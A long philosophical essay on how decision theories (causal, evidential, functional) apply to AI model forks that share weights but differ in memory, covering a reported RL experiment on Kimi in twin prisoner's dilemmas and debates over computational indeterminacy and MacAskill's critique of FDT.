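*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which training changes p. It used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 32 short prompts. In one prompt, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each must hold its price or slash it. Kimi runs one stall, and the other vendor is another instance of the same model, with the same weights, reading the same sheet. If both hold, each scores +1, and if both slash, each scores 0. If only one slashes, it scores +2 and the other −1.

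Let p₁ and p₂ be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. The first player's expected score is then

p₁p₂ − p₁(1 − p₂) + 2(1 − p₁)p₂ = 2p₂ − p₁

A player who cooperates loses one point, and the other player gains two. Since the copies share their weights and prompt, their probabilities of cooperating, p₁ and p₂, are the same number p. Each copy's expected score is therefore p points, which is highest when the model always cooperates.

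Standard reinforcement learning nevertheless pushed Kimi towards defection. At each step, the software sampled 16 answers to a prompt and scored each by its average result against the others. It then adjusted the weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. If Kimi cooperates 90 per cent of the time, answers that cooperate score 0.8 points on average and answers that defect score 1.8, while the average across all answers is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely, which lowers the average score. The method compares answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, much as a causal decision theorist holds her twin's choice fixed.

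Training had converged after 70 steps. In a sample from the first step, Kimi reasoned that an identical instance would match its choice, so it should hold its price. In a sample from the last step, it noticed the same fact but slashed its price because doing so earned more whatever the other instance did.

The change also spread to abstract questions. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, Kimi never answered yes in 20 attempts before training, but did so 18 times afterwards.

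No condition varied memory, and both players in every game had the same weights and the same prompt, so the results are evidence about copies but not about forks. One result suggests that context matters a good deal. When the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the trained model answered no in all 20 attempts. It had learned that most people there favour cooperation, and it reasoned its way to agreeing with them. Naming the forum was enough to reverse an opinion that training had just changed, and a fork's notes could contain many such names.

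Some of the prompts raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 points to 10. If each copy independently cooperates with probability p, each expects 9p − 8p² points. This is highest when p is 9/16, or about 56 per cent, where each expects about 2.5 points, compared with 1 point if both always cooperate. Copies that share the best function for these games will therefore act differently much of the time, so identical behaviour is a poor test of whether they share a function.

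An evidential theorist who already knows p exactly learns nothing more about her copy from her own choice, so with the original payoffs she should defect. If she thinks every value of p is equally likely, cooperating raises her estimate of p to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. By the formula above, cooperating is then worth 1/3 of a point and defecting 2/3, so she still defects. She cooperates if she is sure that p is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. Some commenters on the experiment thought FDT would probably recommend defection in this training too, although its supporters usually say it recommends cooperation in the twin dilemma.

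A version with forks would give the two players different notes and measure p₁ and p₂ separately. Suppose some change to the shared weights, or to a shared instruction, raises p₁ slightly. The first fork loses the amount by which p₁ rises and gains twice the rise in p₂, so it comes out ahead if p₂ rises by more than half as much as p₁. Two forks could pass this test without being perfect twins. Two agents that merely happened to have the same p would fail it if nothing that changed one affected the other.

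### A shared adjudicator

In a proposal from online discussions of decision theory, two agents coordinate through an adjudicator, a computation much smaller than either agent that both run and allow to influence their actions. The agents build this shared decision procedure from their common knowledge about each other, and neither needs to understand the rest of the other's mind. Most accounts instead compare the procedures of two complete agents to see whether they match.

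Proponents argue that nobody can say in general how much knowledge is part of a decision procedure and how much is input. If the procedure includes too much knowledge, two agents no longer run the same one, and if it includes too little, it may never reach a decision in the time available. The right amount also depends on which agents are trying to coordinate, so proponents set the boundary by the agents' common knowledge rather than by either agent's own algorithm.

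Forks could use a rule R, such as "choose the policy with the best average payoff for all copies", as their adjudicator. Each fork would apply R to d without consulting its notes, and R(d) would be "cooperate". In the earlier equation, h(m) becomes a single bit recording whether the fork follows R. Two forks that follow R agree because they carry out the same computation on the same input. Forks that compared only the text of R could ignore everything else in their files, whereas players who compare source code can defect because of a difference in a comment.

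The adjudicator makes clear what twins share, but not how either could be sure that the other will do what R recommends. A fork that computes R(d) and then defects against one that cooperates gets $1,001,000. Proponents compare R to a contract. They say an agent should decide whether to commit to R before knowing its result, and then do what it recommends. This is sensible advice for agents that can commit themselves, but a language model that has read the text of R may still act on something else in its context. Finding R in another fork's memory shows that the fork could follow R, but a player needs to know that it will.

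### The four pairs

The forks in pair 1 are twins if the note about the weather makes no difference to W's choice in the twin dilemma or in similar ones. This is the right result and doesn't require identical memories. If the note did change the choice, the forks would not be twins, even though they share every weight.

In pair 2, the forks' summaries differ because only one fork trusts the other player. The forks are not twins for this dilemma, although they may share g and would make the same choice if they had the same belief. On this view, agents can share a way of deciding without being bound to make the same choice. The first fork believes that it is playing a copy, but it can't count on cooperation without knowing what that copy believes.

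The forks in pair 3 are twins if W ignores the rule "always defect", because h then drops the rule, but not if W follows it. In the second case, the fork without the rule might still defect for some other reason, but that doesn't make the forks twins if h has to work for a range of dilemmas.

This view differs most from the other two on Pair 4. W and W′ may split the work differently, but if their summaries and choices correspond across the relevant dilemmas, the two agents are extensionally equivalent on those dilemmas, like the two versions of Euclid's method. An operator who changed one weight slightly would not have created a new decision procedure. To count as twins, however, W and W′ must also choose in the same way, and we currently have no agreed standard for when two different networks do.

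## The view that no fact settles which algorithm a machine runs

On the fourth view, a machine fits several computational descriptions equally well, and nothing about the machine makes one of them correct. If so, it is pointless to argue over whether a fork's procedure is W, W with m, or something else.

Philosophers have argued for this view from three different problems. The labelling problem is that one physical device can compute two different functions, depending on which of its states we count as 1 and which as 0. The triviality problem is that a rock runs every program if we define running a program loosely enough. The level problem is that a machine running an interpreter also runs whatever program the interpreter executes. The level problem matters most for forks, and a theory can solve the other two without solving it.

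### One gate, two functions

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate, G, with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts).

| | Input 2 low | Input 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 low | Output low | Output low |
| Input 1 high | Output low | Output high |

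If the higher range stands for "true" and the lower for "false", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate G computes AND. If the lower range stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so G computes OR. The gate is the same in both cases. Fresco and colleagues conclude that no fact determines which function it computes. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, goes further by choosing the labels separately for each input and the output, which gives eight functions for one gate.

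Some functions stay the same when the labels "true" and "false" are swapped throughout. NOT, for example, turns true into false and false into true, so it is still NOT after the swap. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, so making a circuit bigger does not protect it from relabelling. By a formula from Fresco and colleagues, they make up a quarter of all functions with two inputs but only one in 65,536 of those with five.

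The problem also affects ordinary arithmetic. The user of a slide rule adds two lengths, but because the scales are logarithmic, this multiplies the numbers printed on them. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this freedom to choose what a machine's states represent from the freedom to choose how to group them. Suppose a device puts out a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low one if both are low, and a medium one otherwise. If "high" means "true", the device is an OR gate when we group medium with high and an AND gate when we group medium with low.

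Labelling does little harm to the comparison of forks. Someone could exchange the labels on every gate in a chip, but the software would still enter the fork's move in the game, and the payoffs would still follow. Anyone who relabelled "defect" as "cooperate" would have to rename the moves in the payoff table too, and would end up with the same game under different names. (MacAskill nevertheless uses a labelling problem against FDT, with calculators that show the minus sign in opposite ways.)

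### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

By Putnam's argument, a rock can count as running an automaton that takes no input and alternates between states A and B. The period from 12:00 to 12:07 can be divided into seven stages of the rock, s₁ to s₇. Outside radiation constantly alters the rock, so Putnam assumes that its exact physical state never repeats. If a is defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. With a standing for A and b for B, this is the sequence the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. Searle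 similarly claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar.

If this were right, there would be no point in asking which program a fork runs. Chalmers replies that implementation depends on what a system *would* do as well as on what it did. For every transition in the automaton's table, it must be true that if the system were in a state corresponding to the first formal state, it would reliably move to one corresponding to the second. The rock fails this test in two ways. With slightly different weather at 12:03, it might have entered a state that is neither a nor b. If the table also has a transition from C to D that never came up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to it.

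Chalmers then shows that an object can pass this test fairly easily. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each unused dial position provides another series of states, which we can assign to the parts of the table that the rock has not used. Such a rock implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind, because they can only follow fixed sequences.

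Automata with input are harder to implement, but he finds a similar loophole. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of all past inputs to the first machine, it meets the definition of implementing the second, though it never tests whether a number is prime. The case of forks is uncomfortably similar, because an agent that logs everything it reads has such a record. By this definition, a fork with a complete log and a dial would implement every finite automaton that gives the same answers, so only the function it computes could distinguish it from other agents.

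Chalmers closes the loophole by giving states an internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, like the squares of a tape, and each component has its own rule for changing. A physical system implements the automaton only if separate parts of the system correspond to the components and affect one another in the same pattern. This requirement is hard to meet. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that can each take 10 values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the system must move from each one to the correct next state. The codes that let untrained networks run a universal machine had to meet a similar requirement.

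Brown, a philosopher at Trinity University, argues that finite automata of this kind that take no input still have trivial implementations. He adds that the formalism represents algorithms poorly, because it allows any computation in a single step. If he is right, we may know that a machine implements such an automaton without knowing which algorithm it runs.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, thinks that Chalmers's requirements for implementing a program are too strict. He imagines that Searle, in the Chinese room, tosses a coin before each step and follows the rulebook only if it lands heads. If every toss lands heads and Searle passes out the correct answer, Schweizer says that Searle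 has carried out the program, even though no law guaranteed that he would.

That seems a fair description of a single run. But a player in the twin dilemma needs to know how the other would choose in circumstances that may not arise, and a trace of one run doesn't show this. Chalmers's stricter condition is therefore the relevant one for decision procedures, whether or not minds require it.

Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even theories strict enough to stop a rock from implementing everything still allow one system to implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this. His own computer was running a text editor and a clock program as he wrote, and he says that no mapping picks out "the" computation an object performs. He doesn't see this as a problem, because whether the object implements any given computation is still an objective matter.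 That is enough for his defence of computational theories of mind, but it doesn't settle which of a fork's computations is its decision procedure.

### Programs inside programs

The level problem can arise without the other two even in a very simple device. Suppose a device has two cells, P and X, each at either low or high voltage. P's voltage never changes. At each tick of a clock, X keeps its voltage if P's is low and switches if P's is high.

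| P | X now | X after the tick |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| High | High | Low |

If one of these devices has P low and a second has P high, we can say that both follow the same procedure, "switch X if P is high", and differ only in their data. We can also say that the first runs the program "keep" and the second runs "switch".

Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 cannot turn "keep" into "switch", so the labelling problem doesn't affect these two programs. They also pass Chalmers's test. His definition lets us leave out physical states that the system can't reach, so we use the top half of the table for one device and the bottom half for the other. Within each half, every transition is reliable. Both descriptions use "low" and "high" for the same voltages, and neither needs an odd grouping of physical states like Putnam's.

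The same is true of any machine with a stored program. Let p be the program and x everything else that changes as the machine runs. At each step, the machine follows the rule

(p, x) → (p, F(p, x))

If p stays fixed, we can also write the rule as

x → Fₚ(x)

where Fₚ(x) is just F(p, x) with p held constant. Whatever makes the first rule true of the machine therefore makes the second true as well. Chalmers describes computers in this way, as automata with adjustable parameters, and he says that for a universal Turing machine the parameters are the program symbols on its tape.

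Interpreters usually need many steps to carry out one step of a program. Stoica's definition of simulation allows for this by ignoring the steps in between, and he regards a simulated computation as no less authentic than the one that simulates it. Schweizer, who rejects Chalmers's requirement of reliable causes, also accepts that virtual machines (computers that exist only as software on other computers) genuinely compute, so the two sides of the triviality debate agree on this point.

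For a fork, p is the memory m, and holding m fixed gives a machine that turns each dilemma d into W(m, d). We can also describe the machine at a lower level, where the weights are numbers that software loads onto a chip, and the same chip and software could run other weights. The table shows what follows for the four test pairs if all the players use the same kind of chip and software.

| Held fixed | Treated as data | Pairs that run the same computation |
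|---|---|---|
| Chip and software | Weights, memory and dilemma | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Chip, software and weights | Memory and dilemma | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Chip, software, weights and memory | Dilemma | None |

Every row accurately describes the same machines. In the last row, the machines in pair 1 may still compute the same function, but the note about the weather makes their steps differ.

Schweizer argues that if a system has two computational interpretations, there is no objective fact about which computation it is performing. That is reasonable for AND and OR, which give different outputs for the same symbols, so we would need a reason to prefer one. It doesn't follow for descriptions at different levels, because all the rows of the table can be true at once. A woman signing a cheque is moving a pen and also paying a bill, and both descriptions are true. The fourth view is therefore wrong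 that there is no fact about what a fork runs. There are several such facts, and a theory of implementation can establish all of them without determining which one describes the decision procedure.

Lower-level descriptions cover more cases, but that alone does not make them more basic. The rule for the whole device with cells P and X covers what would happen if someone changed P, while the description "keep" covers only the case in which P stays low. The fuller rule also holds only under certain conditions, such as intact wires and a working power supply. If the description that covers the most cases were always the right one, an agent's procedure would be that of its chip, or the laws of physics, and all agents on the same kind of chip would be twins.

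We also can't avoid choosing a level by counting the descriptions that two agents share. All four pairs would be twins if sharing at least one true description were enough, but a note about rain would rule a pair out if twins had to share every true description.

### What semantic and mechanistic accounts select

Some philosophers think a theory of computation should pick out one of a system's many descriptions as the computation it performs. On semantic accounts, which Sprevak and Shagrir both defend, the choice depends on what the system's states represent. As Papayannopoulos and colleagues explain Shagrir's view, a device whose states can be grouped in several ways implements all the corresponding functions but typically computes only one of them, and the content of its states determines which. If an alarm system used high voltages in gate G to mean "door open", G would be computing AND.

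A semantic account could settle the labels fairly easily for a frozen model, because the tokens are mostly words or parts of words with public meanings. It might also help to show whether a note works as a rule, since a network that represents "I must defect" is in a different state from one that represents "my last operator wanted me to defect". But content doesn't determine the level of description. Even if the network represents the rule and obeys it, we can say either that W is reading a rule or that the fork is running one, and the rule has the same meaning in both descriptions. Chalmers objects to semantic conditions more generally, because he thinks content is too poorly understood to be a foundation for computation.

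Mechanistic accounts identify a computation by a system's parts and what they do. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, examines two of them. One, Dewhurst's, identifies a computation by physical properties such as voltages, so the choice between AND and OR never arises. But it also implies that two AND gates in the same phone compute different things if their voltages differ slightly. By this standard, two copies of W with the same memory would run different computations on different chips, so even exact copies in the twin dilemma would not share a procedure.

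Coelho Mollo ignores physical differences that don't affect how the whole device behaves. On his account, G computes the same thing as a gate that uses other voltage ranges or water pressure. Applied to memory, his account is close to the view that only the function matters, because "rain" and "dry" fall into the same class if W behaves the same way after reading either. Fresco objects that we can't form the classes until we know which behaviour we want to explain. For forks, that choice also settles the level. To explain how W responds to different customers' files, we treat the files as inputs. To explain why one fork refused every offer last month, we would probably count its standing note "refuse all offers" as part of the mechanism.

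Of these accounts, only Piccinini's seems to give a definite answer. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, report his claim that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", which uses all the differences in input and output that matter to how they function. They test the claim on a circuit with three voltage ranges that moves a robot arm a little, partway or a long way. Someone who watches only the voltages and the arm can't tell whether the circuit computes AND or OR. Its maximal task is neither, since that task uses all three ranges. Fresco and colleagues doubt that systems always perform their maximal task.

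The maximal task of a frozen model is the entire mapping from contexts to answers, so on Piccinini's account the weights would be the procedure and memory would be input. But the chip also has a maximal task, which is to run any weights that fit on it, and for that task the weights are data. We can treat the weights as the procedure only if we have already decided that the system is the network and not the chip.

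One could instead go by what the designers intended. Dennett, whom Fresco, Copeland and Wolf quote, wrote that the designer's choice determines which physical changes in an artefact count as input, whereas a brain has no designer. A fork has at least two designers, whose intentions may differ. The company that trained W may have intended everything in the context to count as input, while the operator who wrote "always defect" intended the note to govern how the fork plays.

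### Separate stores for weights and context

An engineer might reply that the hardware can settle which level of description identifies the algorithm. Suppose a manufacturer built the weights permanently into a chip's circuits and stored the context in a separate, rewritable memory. It would then seem natural to call the weights the procedure and the context its data.

Storing W and m separately would help with the triviality problem. Chalmers suggests that the components of an automaton's state should correspond to distinct regions of the physical system, as W and m would on this chip. But a physical boundary between them doesn't show that m is outside the procedure. For example, old games consoles had fixed circuits, and the program they ran was the game on a separate, replaceable cartridge.

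A program doesn't need its own physical region. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) considers a computer that imitates another computer's processor, one component at a time. A single component's state might be a number from zero to seven, which the computer stores as three binary digits on three different memory chips. The operating system may later move some of this data to a hard disk and back to a new place in memory without affecting the imitation. If the parts of a processor can be scattered this way, a fork's procedure could also be split between circuits and notes.

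A better version of the objection is that the weights transform the context, and not the other way around. This difference is real, but a note near the start of the context can still change how the network uses everything after it, because in a transformer's attention, numbers computed from one token help determine how much another token contributes. The weights govern this influence, much as the universal machine's own rules govern what the program on its tape can do.

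The hardware would also affect how easily an operator could change a fork's notes or weights. On the etched chip, she could replace the notes in a second but would need a new chip to replace the weights. The other player, however, needs to know which changes would alter the fork's choice, rather than how easy they are to make. Deleting the sentence "always defect" from the notes might alter it, while slightly changing a few thousand weights might not.

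## Whether functional decision theory needs a fact about sameness of algorithm

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that FDT gives definite advice only if there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm, and that there is no such fact. The argument fails as he states it, because FDT does not need the algorithms to be the same. But applying FDT does require knowing how one system's output depends on another's, and nobody knows how to establish that for agents that share weights but not memories.

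### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary one displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

If the minus sign means abroad what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then outputs the negative of the result, so the two devices run different algorithms. But perhaps people there write the minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, in which case the devices run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that no deeper fact settles which description is correct. There are only two physical processes, in his view, and people's conventions for reading them.

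MacAskill applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent. On one reading of its outputs, the simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends taking one box. On another reading, the simulation runs a different algorithm, so its match with her choice is a mere correlation, which FDT disregards, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill considers the choice of reading arbitrary and concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate.

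A defender could look for a theory of physical computation that says when two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill replies that under almost all such theories, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. Suppose that part of the US economy is isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, meaning that its states match the algorithm's states one to one and change in the same pattern. When the agent imagines her algorithm giving a different output, she must also imagine a different economy. If the economy she imagines with "defect" were worth $2 million more to her, she would defect against her twin, although her choice doesn't affect the economy.

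### Demski's replies

Demski accepts that this is a big challenge for FDT, because nobody knows what logical counterfactuals, or claims about what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, look like. He points to simplified models in which such claims are well defined. In one, the agent uses what she can prove to work out which actions are possible, so she has definite alternatives to compare even though she is deterministic.

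Demski also compares logical counterfactuals to a Bayesian's prior probabilities. No objective fact fixes those either, yet the Bayesian still uses them to choose. He admits that adding more indeterminacy makes things worse. The comparison has another weakness. Bayesians with different priors usually come to agree as they gather evidence, but nobody can gather evidence in the same way about a function's other possible output, because the function never produces it. If one fork regards the two choices as linked and the other doesn't, the first may cooperate and get nothing.

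Demski's last reply is that he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism suffers depends on which computations occur in it. MacAskill's claim would rule out any such view of the mind. This is a fair challenge to MacAskill, but a computational theory of mind needs less than FDT does. Chalmers, for example, allows one machine to run many computations at once, as long as there is an objective fact about each. An FDT agent also has to know which of them to imagine changing. Demski agrees that a successful account should not imply that physical processes run so many algorithms at once.

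MacAskill has a related objection, that FDT's advice changes abruptly. If we gradually turn a simple physical process into a predictor, FDT must switch at some point from recommending two boxes to recommending one. An operator could create a similar series of cases by adding notes to one fork's memory, one at a time. Demski answers that all theories based on expected value have such jumps. CDT's advice, for example, can switch after a tiny change in the agent's confidence about what causes what. This is a good answer if the link between the forks weakens gradually, because the expected values then change gradually and only the advice jumps. But if "same algorithm" is all or nothing, a single extra note could reduce the expected value of cooperating by $1,000,000.

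### Dependence without identity

A more direct reply is that FDT doesn't require the calculators to run the same algorithm. Let f₁(x) be the number that the ordinary calculator displays for the sum x, and f₂(x) the number that the foreign one displays. Then

f₂(x) = −f₁(x)

Setting f₁(x) to 7336 sets f₂(x) to −7336. If we instead decide that the foreign sign marks positive numbers, the equation becomes f₂(x) = f₁(x). Under either convention, setting the first output sets the second, and the foreign screen shows the same marks.

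The reply also works when the outputs are choices. Suppose a machine gives the twin dilemma to an exact copy of the agent, with the same memory, and then enters the opposite of the copy's answer. If the agent's function outputs "cooperate", the machine defects and she gets nothing. If it outputs "defect", the machine cooperates and she gets $1,001,000. Under FDT, she should therefore defect, and she needn't decide whether the copy and the machine together run her algorithm or a different one.

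Yudkowsky and Soares introduce subjunctive dependence with systems that compute the same function, but they don't limit it to such systems. In one of their examples, a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays. What she writes subjunctively depends on the calculator's output, although she does no arithmetic. They also say the predictor in Newcomb's problem only has an accurate model of the agent's function and doesn't literally implement it. They require the agent to imagine changes in everything that depends on its function's output, and in nothing else.

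MacAskill anticipates this reply in a parenthesis, saying that the same problem would affect any account of when one process depends on another. He is wrong about the minus sign, because the dependence survives the relabelling. But dependence is more than matching outputs, since once two agents have chosen, we can always relabel one agent's move to match the other's. The equation for the calculators is more informative because it holds for every sum.

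Even that equation doesn't specify which output depends on which, since we could equally write f₁(x) = −f₂(x). FDT's graph needs that direction. An agent who computes f₁ would change both outputs if the arrow ran from f₁ to f₂, but only her own if it ran the other way. The sensible solution is to give the two functions a single node and add the change of sign afterwards. We can do this for the calculators because we know the rule that connects them.

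### The missing arrow between forks

For forks with memories m₁ and m₂, the outputs that matter are W(m₁, d) and W(m₂, d). Their values are separate mathematical facts, and no known rule derives one from the other. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere would not create or remove a link between the two outputs. Whether setting one output would change the other depends on the graph G.

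| Connection in G | What the first fork expects if it switches to "cooperate" | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | The second fork's choice stays the same | Defect |
| Both outputs depend on one shared node | The second fork switches too | Cooperate |
| The second fork obeys a note and ignores the shared node | The second fork's choice stays the same | Defect |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that working out such graphs from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Pearl has explained how to infer causes from data, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure his framework can handle them. MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note" because it doesn't explain how to infer these dependences. This criticism is much stronger than his argument about calculators.

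A proof can sometimes connect two agents' decisions. In an example from online discussions, one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their program treats the two colour words alike. If we swap "red" and "blue" throughout a record of the first twin's computation, we get a correct record of the second's. The same swap turns any proof that one twin cooperates into a proof that the other does.

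The same reasoning would make the forks in pair 1 twins if W treated the notes about rain and dry weather alike. But a trained network represents "rain" and "dry" by different numbers, so swapping the words in a record of its computation would not give another correct record. An experimenter can still test whether the two notes lead to the same answer. Agreement would be some evidence for a shared node, but it wouldn't show that if one answer had been different, the other would have been too. The last row of the table covers pair 3 when W obeys the rule "always defect".

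A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* calls the similarity of algorithms FDT's "other unsolved problem". Without a solution, the commenter says, we would get only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with copies that have identical source code. The commenter would prefer a test of whether two agents are similar enough for a particular decision. Self-FDT would not settle what forks should do, because we would first have to decide whether their notes are part of their source code.

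### Supposing the impossible

Even an agent who faces an exact copy of herself must imagine something mathematically impossible, namely that her function gives an output it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains the difficulty. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, for example when they assume that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. But anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two lets us derive that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

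Schwarz's second worry is that making the supposition leaves the agent's probabilities inconsistent, because she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler principles, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that suppositions keep probabilities consistent.

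Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They therefore regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. This is a good reply for an agent who is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know which of her outputs is the impossible one. But it leaves open what else she should change when she imagines each output.

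Schwarz's third worry is about this and applies directly to forks. Suppose FDT outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. Schwarz asks whether we can still assume it outputs B′ for the second problem when we imagine it outputting A for the first. If we can't, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

For forks, the two problems are (m₁, d) and (m₂, d). Under FDT, the forks should cooperate only if the two outputs change together, which requires the kind of connection between problems that Schwarz is worried about.

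His Procreation case shows how such a connection can lead to strange advice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Like forks, father and son apply one procedure to different memories. Removing the arrow between their decisions would avoid this advice, but removing it between forks would also remove their reason to cooperate. A theorist who wants the arrow in one case but not the other has to explain the difference.

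*Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. One is that addition has an exception for this pair alone. Then 6288 + 1047 + 1 could still be 7336, so the result would depend on how we grouped the numbers. Another is that the plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction, which would change most other sums as well. We can imagine a different value of W(m₁, d) in the same two ways. If W has an exception for (m₁, d) alone, W(m₂, d) stays the same, but if W is a different function throughout, W(m₂, d) may change too.

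*Contaminated Worlds Theory* also tentatively answers the worry that anything follows from a contradiction. The agent would discard every supposition that lets her prove something like 0 = 1. But that rule would leave only the action that FDT actually recommends, and she would have nothing to compare it with.

Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem. This is possible, since some agents do choose A. But a fork would still have to decide whether its "kind" includes every copy of W or only copies with similar notes.

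### Testing for a match that an agent can use

The dispute resumed in 2026, when critics argued in online essays that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. In their view, there is no fact about whether a merely similar algorithm's output would change if the agent's did.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* responds by giving up on a general definition of sameness. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for an isomorphism φ between her own decision function f and some process g in the world:

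g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

Here φ translates the inputs and outputs of f into those of g. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers, so the calculators count as isomorphic whatever the minus sign means. The agent assumes that by choosing f she also sets g, and allows for the chance that φ isn't real. She acts on φ only if she expects to do better than she would with CDT.

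This condition also handles the example of the US economy. An agent can ignore a match that she doesn't know how to benefit from, and nobody has yet proposed a plausible way to benefit from a match with the economy. MacAskill could still say that the match exists, but it would no longer affect her choice.

An isomorphism can be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture may react alike to a low offer and differ in everything else, and forks likewise need to match only in games like the twin dilemma. To find a match, an agent can compare code, run both systems on many inputs, and search for inputs on which they differ. An agent who finds no usable match follows causal decision theory.

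This is sensible practical advice, but a match between two functions doesn't show that changing one would change the other. Suppose one fork cooperates after reasoning about the dilemma, while the other obeys the note "always cooperate". They might give the same answers for every set of payoffs anyone tried. But if the first fork defected, the second would still cooperate, and the first would gain $1,000. Testers who searched thoroughly would probably find the difference, for example by telling both forks that their opponent always defects.

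For a gene correlated with taking both boxes, *Pragmatic FDT* sets a stricter standard and requires that we see the gene change depending on the agent's decision. Even exact copies in separate rooms would fail that test, because neither copy's choice causes any change in the other. The case for treating the copies as linked has to come from knowing how they work, and we know much less about how two different sets of notes affect W.

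*Pragmatic FDT* also accepts that agents will decide differently if some are better than others at finding isomorphisms. For example, if only the first fork's notes help it find φ, the first fork cooperates while the second follows CDT and defects. The first fork then gets nothing, and φ turns out to be false.

### Committing before the copies separate

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT's advice as a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. The essay concedes in a footnote that one still needs the correct counterfactuals for an agent "similar but not identical to you". Forks are agents of this kind, but the essay leaves the problem of finding those counterfactuals to the debate between causal and evidential theorists.

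If an operator creates forks by duplicating a memory file, however, an early commitment can avoid the problem. Suppose an agent expects the duplication and cares equally about both forks. It adds "cooperate with my copies" to its notes, and both forks inherit the instruction. If both follow it, each gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. A causal theorist can approve of writing the note, because it causes both forks to cooperate. For forks that began with empty memories, the operator could write the note instead. In either case, later notes might lead one fork to ignore the instruction.

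### What causal and evidential theorists estimate instead

A causal theorist can leave open whether forks run the same algorithm. In the twin dilemma, she recommends defecting without estimating how likely the other fork is to cooperate. In other games she needs an estimate. Suppose choosing A pays $3 if the other fork also chooses A and nothing if it doesn't, while choosing B always pays $2. She recommends A only if the probability that the other fork will choose A is above two-thirds. Knowing that both forks use W may help her estimate that probability.

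She also needs to know what causes what, for example whether one fork's move will reach the other's memory before the next round. An experimenter can find out by setting one fork's move at random and watching what the other does, but no comparable experiment is available for FDT's graph.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who thinks FDT and causal decision theory disagree less than they seem to. The correspondent suggests that FDT may be a way of formalising problems with very good predictors so that standard causal methods give the right answer. If so, whoever analyses the forks' game has to decide whether their choices vary together before applying any theory to it.

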